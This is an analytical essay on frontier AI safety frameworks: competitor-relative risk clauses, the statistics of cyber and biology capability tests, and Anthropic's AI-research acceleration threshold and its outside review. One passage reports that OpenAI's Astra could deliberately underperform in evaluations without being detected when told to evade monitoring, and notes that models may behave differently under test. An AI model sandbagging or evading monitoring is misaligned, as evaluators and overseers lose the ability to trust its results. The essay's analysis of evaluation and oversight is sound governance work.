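A fixed baseline also causes a problem once attackers can download a capable model. A new model with the same abilities may then add almost no risk, yet it will still fail a comparison with the world before AI. Its developer would have to pay for strict safeguards, or withhold the model from people who would use it for defence or medicine, while attackers kept using the one they had downloaded. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* notes that fixed standards could handicap a developer whose competitors take fewer precautions, but it also warns that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep".

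Several companies have dealt with this by adding marginal-risk clauses to their frameworks, which let them relax safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's April 2025 clause was among the more careful. The company first had to confirm rigorously that the other model existed and lacked comparable safeguards. It could then relax its own safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

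That last condition still allows a large drop in protection. Suppose a company blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor blocks 90 per cent. The company could drop to 91 per cent and still be more protective than its competitor, although nine times as many dangerous requests would get through.

Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the current state of the art. But unlike most new trains, a new AI model adds to the systems already in use instead of replacing one. The transport principle also requires new systems to match the best existing practice, while a marginal-risk clause can let the least careful developer set the standard. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because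 a competitor had caused more deaths.

The argument that relaxing safeguards adds no risk when a riskier model is already available holds only if attackers know about that model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from having both. But a criminal may know only the most famous chatbot or be unable to run a downloaded model, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. If each of two models independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99 per cent, however similar the models are.

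A company would also have to judge a competitor's model from outside. It may overestimate the model's abilities by relying on the competitor's publicity, or underestimate safeguards that the competitor keeps secret. Either mistake would make relaxing its own safeguards seem more justified, and it already has a commercial interest in relaxing them. Koessler and colleagues also see a danger in counting competitors' unreleased models, since each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

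Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to a defense that asbestos mine operators could raise. Suppose a worker spends time at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each operator could truthfully claim that taking precautions would have made no difference, because the other four had taken none. Some courts would hold all five liable anyway. The analogy is a good argument against letting a company avoid blame, but it doesn't show that one company's safeguards would have protected anybody.

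Marginal risk is therefore more useful for choosing safeguards than for deciding whether a model is dangerous. A developer can use a fixed baseline to decide when a model needs safeguards, then estimate how much each one would reduce harm, given what attackers already have. The developer should publish both comparisons so that outsiders can see total risk rising even when the latest model adds little.

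The case for relaxing safeguards is strongest when the other model's weights are already public and the developer offers its own model only through an interface. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available, but says developers should still test again whenever the training, tools or form of release changes materially. The case is weakest when a developer cites a competitor's hosted model to justify publishing its own weights, because the competitor can strengthen its filters or withdraw its model the following week, while the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

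## When does a test result show that a model has crossed the limit?

The cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed depends on one test, "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a corporate network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built it. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. Testers run a model through the simulation several times and count how often it completes the attack. They then have to decide what a result such as 2 successes in 10 attempts shows about the model.

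Researchers can't safely stage a biological attack in the same way, so they run randomised trials. They give some people an AI model, leave others with ordinary tools, and compare how well the two groups do at laboratory or planning tasks.

### What ten attempts can show

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed none of its 10 attempts. Two months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Decoder then reported 2 completions for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported scores of 3 for GPT-5.5 and 6 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, finished once in 10 attempts when AISI and its American counterpart tested it, according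 to TechInformed.

The last column of the table shows the true completion rates compatible with each count, using the exact Clopper-Pearson method at 95 per cent confidence.

| Model | Complete attacks | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3 to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, May result | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
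| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

The 31 per cent in the first row is the highest success rate that the method treats as consistent with ten straight failures. A model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about 2.5 per cent of the time (0.69 to the power of 10), which is the method's cutoff. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 as below 5 per cent, but ten failures can't establish that. A model with a 5 per cent success rate would fail all ten attempts 60 per cent of the time. Ruling out a 5 per cent rate at one-sided 95 per cent confidence takes 59 straight failures, the smallest number for which the chance of failing every attempt (0.95 to the power of 59) is below 0.05.

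Ten attempts are also too few to rank the models. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as wide as 2 successes against 6 would occur about 17 per cent of the time. On these counts alone, the rise from 3 to 6 between the two versions of Mythos Preview could also be chance. But AISI had further evidence, because the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the older one had failed to complete.

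Because the attack has 32 steps, a small improvement in a model can sharply raise the share of attacks it completes. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, finishes 3 per cent of its attacks. At 95 per cent per step it finishes 19 per cent, and at 98 per cent it finishes 52 per cent. A threshold based on complete attacks therefore gives little warning. The number of steps completed is a better early sign. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, up from 11 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released three months earlier.

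### Is one success enough?

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed requiring stronger safeguards only when the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the completion rate is above zero. They didn't want one lucky run to be enough to distinguish the rate from zero.

This doesn't guard against a single lucky success. After one success in *n* attempts, the lower end of the interval is 1 − 0.975^(1/*n*), which is 0.25 per cent for 10 attempts and 0.025 per cent for 100. The lower end is zero only if the model never succeeds, so the rule amounts to requiring at least one complete attack.

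The simpler rule is still defensible. A model is very unlikely to guess its way through 32 steps that build on each other. A fault in the simulation, such as a shortcut its designers overlooked, is more likely to make a single success misleading than luck is. Testers can look for such faults by reading the record of the run, but a confidence interval can't reveal them. If failures don't alert anyone, attackers can also keep trying, and a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

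Someone who cares about reliability could require the lower end of the interval to exceed a stated rate, such as 5 per cent. At that rate, a model would need at least 3 successes in 10 attempts. Kimi K3 would not meet this requirement, and GPT-5.5 would meet it only on its May result, not its first. The next table gives the chance that a model triggers safeguards under three possible rules.

| True completion rate | At least 1 success in 10 | At least 3 successes in 10 | At least 1 success in 59 |
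|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.01% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | Nearly 100% |
| 60% | Nearly 100% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

A test that requires three successes in ten attempts will almost never flag a weak model, but two times out of three it will also miss a model that succeeds on one attempt in five. The dispute over average and early yaw in bullets involved a similar choice between typical and exceptional results. Here the number of attempts is the bigger problem. Under the one-success rule, a ten-attempt test is more likely than not to miss a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent, and a developer could make a miss even more likely by running only five attempts.

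Anterola and colleagues say that testers should fix the number of attempts in advance, but they don't propose a number. More attempts needn't cost much. If a million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) cost $5, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens costs $500, and 59 attempts cost $29,500.

### The conditions behind a score

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the models were still improving when they reached that limit. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. An attacker with more money could therefore succeed with a model that had failed every test, which is why the July proposal sets both the token budget and the software that connects the model to the network.

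The token budget also affects how much evidence there is. Anterola and colleagues record 0 successes in 15 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, but AISI explains that only 5 of its runs went up to 100 million tokens. Five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 52 per cent.

AISI gives models only 2.5 million tokens and simple supporting software for its shorter cyber tasks. It accepts that this understates what the models can do because it wants to compare them over time. Even so, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the limit. When models solve nearly everything in a test, the test is saturated and can no longer show how much harder a task they could manage. Results from a tightly limited test are useful for following a trend but are poor evidence that a model *can't* do something.

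The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones. The model starts with access to it, no defenders respond, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. Failures also need careful interpretation. The April version of Mythos Preview didn't complete "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test didn't show what it could do with the industrial ones.

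OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity on its ability to attack many well-protected systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports that in its tests the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses but didn't successfully attack any "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true, since a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. But OpenAI's threshold refers to "hardened" systems, and without an agreed list of the defences such a system must have, two competent testers could disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

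A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities unprompted, but it does make a low score harder to trust. A high score is easier to trust, because a model can't complete a 32-step attack in a sound simulation unless it has the ability to do so.

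### Trials with people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which began in June 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that stood in for producing a virus.

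Four people with AI models (5.2 per cent) and five people without them (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate to as little as about a quarter or raised it to as much as 2.6 times what it was without them.

There were signs of a modest benefit. The group with AI models did better on four of five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in this group than in the comparison group reached the step. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker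 evidence than the comparison they had planned. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, also describes a positive trend that wasn't statistically significant.

Whether this is reassuring depends on how large an effect would matter. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement. They also recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers can claim that a model is safe only if the plausible effects all lie within limits set beforehand. The upper end of the laboratory trial's interval is 2.62, so the data rule out a fivefold improvement but not a doubling.

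A trial would have to be much larger to detect a doubling of the success rate than a fivefold improvement. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without a model, the usual approximation gives about 44 people in each group for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a fivefold improvement. For the same chance of detecting a doubling, researchers need about 440 in each group, nearly six times as many as took part in the trial.

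Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models answered more than 17 per cent of biology problems correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for novices with only the internet. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracy rates is nearer 3.4. The improvement is large by either measure, but it applies to computer-based problems.

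The need for practical laboratory skill that people can't get from text can explain at most part of the gap. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The 2026 models they checked no longer made several of those mistakes. The trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but a repeat with current models could find a larger effect.

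### When the decision rule is too strict

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model for Amazon with 527 non-experts, 139 of them in biology (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The participants wrote attack plans with either the model or ordinary internet search, and experts rated the plans without knowing which tool the writer had used. Some participants wrote a new plan with the model, and others used it to revise a plan they had written without it.

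The researchers decided in advance what would count as material uplift. At least one rating had to improve by a tenth of its scale or more, and the improvement had to be statistically significant after correcting for testing many ratings at once. Both conditions had to hold for new plans as well as revised ones. The model met this standard for radiological weapons but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the limits.

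Setting the rule beforehand stops a company from changing the threshold after seeing the results, and requiring a minimum effect size keeps trivial differences from counting. But each extra condition makes it easier to miss a real effect. If a comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement, testing ten ratings with the Bonferroni correction, the method Gupta and colleagues used, lowers that chance to about 50 per cent. Also requiring two such independent comparisons to both succeed lowers it to about 25 per cent.

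Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this correction can hide real risks, and recommend reporting results with and without it. Requiring both comparisons is also hard to justify on safety grounds, because a model that greatly improves new plans is dangerous even if it doesn't improve old ones. Gupta and colleagues themselves found that the two effects could go in opposite directions.

Their results also show that expert-quality answers aren't enough to establish uplift. The experts rated 19 per cent of the model-assisted work in biology as at or above expert level, but the plans didn't improve enough to meet the rule.

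The comparison group can also change the finding. Reflection tested whether its model Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3 did. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and its result wasn't statistically significant. Because the baseline was another recent model, even a large trial couldn't have shown how much Beam helps novices beyond what an internet search does.

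### From a novice in a laboratory to a real attack

A laboratory trial tests whether beginners can learn some of the skills an attacker needs. It doesn't cover obtaining dangerous materials, avoiding the police or releasing anything, so success in the trial can overstate the danger. The trial could also understate the danger, because participants worked alone for eight weeks, while a determined group could take a year. METR (2026), whose staff helped run the trial, notes that 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image for a model to examine, which might have helped them find their mistakes. People may also get better at using the models, and other companies may build tools that make the models more useful.

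Novices may also be the wrong people to study. A specialist who needs help with one hard step could gain much more from a model than a beginner who struggles with every step, and could do more damage. METR considers trials with experts essential but much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

Researchers can partly check whether a safe task predicts performance on a dangerous one by testing how well it predicts performance on similar safe tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that it should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks. This is a modest requirement, since nearly three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained, and researchers must still judge whether the prediction extends from the safe tasks to the dangerous one.

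For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to make that step. They predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, so they evidently didn't expect the risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success. Their estimate is a reasonable guide for planning, but it is as untested as other forecasts about biological weapons.

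Cheaper biology tests can't fill the gap, because they are saturated too. Leading models already match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a model can carry out biology tasks that also require software skills. When models did worse than experts on such benchmarks, a developer could argue from the low score that its model was safe. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, as the laboratory trial showed, so the developer can't tell from the score whether its model is safe. Trials are too slow to run for each release. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster tests.

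### Which way should doubt count?

Many test results leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous. A developer can wait to add safeguards until tests show that a model has the dangerous ability, or it can keep safeguards in place until tests rule the ability out. If the limit is a 5 per cent completion rate on AISI's network, Claude Opus 4.6 needs safeguards under the second approach but not the first. Similarly, if the limit in biology is a doubling of novices' success, the laboratory trial doesn't show whether the models of 2025 crossed it.

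Developers have used both approaches. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached its High threshold in biology, but treated the model as if it had. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. By contrast, Anterola and colleagues describe test results for GPT-5.5's cyber abilities that clearly crossed OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI strengthened its internal controls after deciding that Astra might reach the Critical level, and later announced that Astra had reached it.

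The right approach depends on how much harm each mistake would do. To use invented figures, suppose that safeguards cost a developer and its users $50 million, that releasing a dangerous model without them would do $5 billion of damage, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. They are worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 per cent. If the only effective measure were to withhold the model, at a cost of $2 billion, the chance would have to be above 40 per cent. One standard of proof therefore can't suit every response, and weak evidence can justify monitoring or identity checks without justifying a halt.

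False alarms do harm people. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also block some questions from vaccine researchers. METR argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly because using them early lets developers find and reduce such errors.

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it encourages more thorough testing. A developer that needs safeguards only after a demonstrated success has a reason to run few attempts on a small budget. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of failing five attempts in a row. If the developer has to rule the ability out, five failures are not enough evidence, so it has a reason to pay for more attempts and better tests.

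The drawback is that "cannot be ruled out" may come to apply to every new model, and it would then no longer help anyone decide which ones need the strongest protection. Even a model that fails every trial could have a success rate above zero, so the developer has to state which rate matters and how confident it needs to be that the model's rate is lower. Loosely worded thresholds cause the same problem. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that on a literal reading of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, "many models already" provided significant help. It said that this reading didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, and that it would probably revise the wording.

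A developer that offers a model only through its own service can start with moderate safeguards and tighten them if a later trial shows that the model is more dangerous. Publishing the weights removes that option, so the case for ruling out the dangerous ability before release is much stronger. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights. The model had succeeded once in ten attempts on an undefended network, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 45 per cent, and anyone who downloads it can run as many attempts as they can afford.

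## Who sets an AI threshold, and what happens when a model nears it?

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for AI-accelerated research three times in 2026, then disclosed in November that it had met the threshold. The company chose the wording, measured its own progress, and decided what should follow.

The threshold concerns how much AI models speed up the work of building better ones. Faster research can't itself be measured in deaths or dollars, but Anthropic tracks it because it could make the other dangers in its policy, including help with new biological weapons, develop very quickly.

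### Four wordings in fourteen months

The table gives the versions that matter here. "Effective scaling" means the combined gain from more computing power and better algorithms.

| Version | In force from | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Lower level: a model able to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Upper level: one that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
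| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | The same doubling, now explicitly of progress in overall AI capabilities |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

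On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that level and kept only a form of the upper one.

If a model had reached the lower level, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from a model with goals of its own. The company had already promised similar reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it kept part of this requirement. But GovAI notes that version 3.0 also dropped the company's implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. One of Anthropic's reasons was that such severe consequences had given it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. This is a good argument for consequences that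 a company can bear, but also a reason to doubt that a company should be the only judge of whether it has crossed a threshold.

### Doubling the pace of what?

Readers could take version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy to mean either doubling the progress of AI or doubling what researchers get done. In April, Anthropic said that it meant progress and that this clarification didn't significantly change the policy's substance, although the two readings set very different limits.

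Anthropic illustrates the measure with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, a ninefold gain overall. Fitting two years of such progress into one would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach that total, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes much more than three times the labour, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the METR researcher Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times the labour. On the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress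 by a factor of 1.41 and overall progress by only about 21 per cent.

Cotra estimates that AI would now have to speed up researchers roughly tenfold to double the pace of progress, because the easier discoveries get used up. Anthropic staff have informally reported a twelvefold gain. If that is even roughly right, the company passed the version 3.0 threshold long ago under the productivity reading.

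In version 3.4, Anthropic also decided not to count cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old pace as good ideas became scarcer, but AI tools kept it at the old pace, then AI has doubled progress compared with a world without those tools, but progress hasn't accelerated. Anthropic excluded such cases because it wants to detect the start of a loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. That aim is sensible, but the rule now misses a company whose research depends heavily on AI as long as its overall pace is steady.

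Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this threshold and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons among those the company had changed since its previous report. According to the AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company described a doubling as a possible early warning rather than proof that the danger had arrived. The most acute danger it described was an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. At the ninefold annual rate in the policy's example, that much progress would take about three to ten years.

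### A threshold met in advance

The August report covered models up to 15 July. The first way to reach the threshold was for a model to be able to replace the research staff, and Anthropic's models were still some way short of that. The company's best internal model, Model 2, diagnosed 62.8 per cent of a set of past research problems, and the company thought a model that could replace its staff would score about 85 per cent.

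Anthropic was much closer to the threshold by the second route. In the public version, it wrote that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

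METR also made its own estimates of how fast Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 compared with the preceding year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
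| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A second difficulty, besides whether 1.9 is close enough to two, is that the policy requires a comparison with progress made without much help from AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would have been about 1.18 times the old one. The actual pace is about 1.6 times that, so on a strict reading METR's central figures fall short of a doubling. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, compared the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

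Anthropic's disclosures to investors changed quickly while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive filings. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

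Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, was dated one day earlier. In it, the company wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the card covers only that model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

Using expectations is reasonable here, since an early-warning threshold is of little use if it is met only after the acceleration has finished. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It also kept METR from publishing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models.

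### Looking for a break in the trend

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the paper by Anterola and colleagues that proposed the cyber threshold, also proposes a simpler test for AI research. Testers measure progress, fit a trend and look for a break from it. The test needs no forecast, and anyone with the scores can repeat it.

The disadvantage is that a change in pace can take months to detect. Suppose a company's models gain an average of 1 point a month on an index, and individual models vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the pace doubles, a model finished one month later will average only 1 point above the old trend, which could easily be chance. After four months the average gap is 4 points, or two standard deviations, and a tester might reasonably conclude that the pace has changed. By then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in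 eight months at the old pace. Testing more models would shorten the delay, but the scores would still come after the research that produced them.

The answer also depends on which models the tester can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. Internal models make the case for lasting acceleration much stronger. An outsider who ran the three steps on public scores could therefore miss the break that insiders could see.

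A break may also have causes other than AI, such as a company buying more chips or hiring more people. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain what it saw at Anthropic, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025. Such factors affect the baseline. Suppose progress ran at 10 points a year, rose to 14 for reasons unrelated to AI, and then reached 20 with AI's help. The new pace is double the original pace but only about 1.4 times the 14-point pace. Anthropic's policy uses as its baseline the fastest pace that lasted for at least three generations of models without much help from AI, so a company could argue over whether the 14-point pace had lasted long enough to count.

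The trend test is the better basis for a common rule because several companies could apply it the same way and publish the scores. It would have to cover unreleased models, and an outside body would have to hold the data. A forecast could then justify acting sooner, but no company should be able to use one to explain away a break in the trend that has already appeared.

### What crossing it required

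Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to a set of plans but does not require it to halt. The company is to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work, test its models systematically for misaligned behaviour, and become better than outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its safeguards. It must also report on this work, with review by at least one disinterested outsider.

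Anthropic said in April that it had launched the security projects. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met its goal for finding weaknesses on 6 October, nearly three months early, by comparing an automated system with its bounty programmes. That comparison covered the filters against biological weapons, so it is weak evidence about other safeguards.

Anthropic faces a stricter requirement if it has built, or will imminently build, a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development if it can't. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead, and the obligation doesn't apply if a competitor is close.

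Anthropic had handled doubt about a threshold differently in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. The added safeguards included filters and tighter security for the model's weights. Users could still use the model for nearly everything else, so the precaution had relatively little downside. The equivalent precaution for AI research would limit the company's own use of its best models, which would slow the work it depends on to keep up with competitors.

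The 2025 decision is also open to criticism because, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed the security standard it was about to apply so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that misuse by large numbers of people was more likely to come from a widely shared way of getting around the filters than from theft by an employee. That may well be right, but Anthropic will struggle to convince outsiders that the timing didn't matter.

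### Criticism and a pause

Mowshowitz makes this complaint about thresholds in general. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find a way around it. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, and he thought the new wording for AI research was harder to follow but acceptable. But he objects that companies change rules too readily when a model is about to test them. Anthropic partly answers this in its changelog, where it says that the start of runaway acceleration has proved difficult to define and that discussion kept turning up new cases.

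Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, objected to the research itself, condemning Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Mowshowitz praised the company for giving METR access, but wanted Congress to subpoena the evidence Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers.

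In its filing, Anthropic said only that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the same essay, he set out principles for legislation and argued that the risk depends partly on whether developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

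The pause went further than the policy required, and it must have cost the company sales. But it covers general release, while the danger this threshold addresses comes from models used inside the company. A developer that withheld every new model from customers could still use those models to build the next ones. Limiting that would require a rule about the pace of development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy proposal on this.

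### Who checks the developer?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board.

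This is a stronger internal check than most companies have, but the people making the first judgement still had a lot at stake. The November offering was for 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. The offering may also have helped outsiders learn of the decision, because US law penalises companies that mislead investors about important risks, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

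Outside review has been useful but limited. Reviewers have worked under different terms each time:

- In May 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February report on automated research, the second anticipating changes that the company was expected to make to its public text.
- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.
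- For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR took no payment for the last assessment and could tell readers when redactions affected its conclusions. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR also had no power to make Anthropic do anything. Its most valuable contribution was to show that the public phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" stood for a private estimate of almost exactly two, because readers of the public report couldn't have known how close the company was to the threshold.

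Anthropic's written rules for outside review are stricter than the terms METR worked under. A reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and may publish criticism freely if it leaves out confidential details. Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one reviewer with only the redactions needed for legal reasons. But this full process is required only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded crosses the research threshold, or when the trust asks for it. The November decision named no such model. GovAI comments that the company will effectively be "grading its own homework" under this arrangement.

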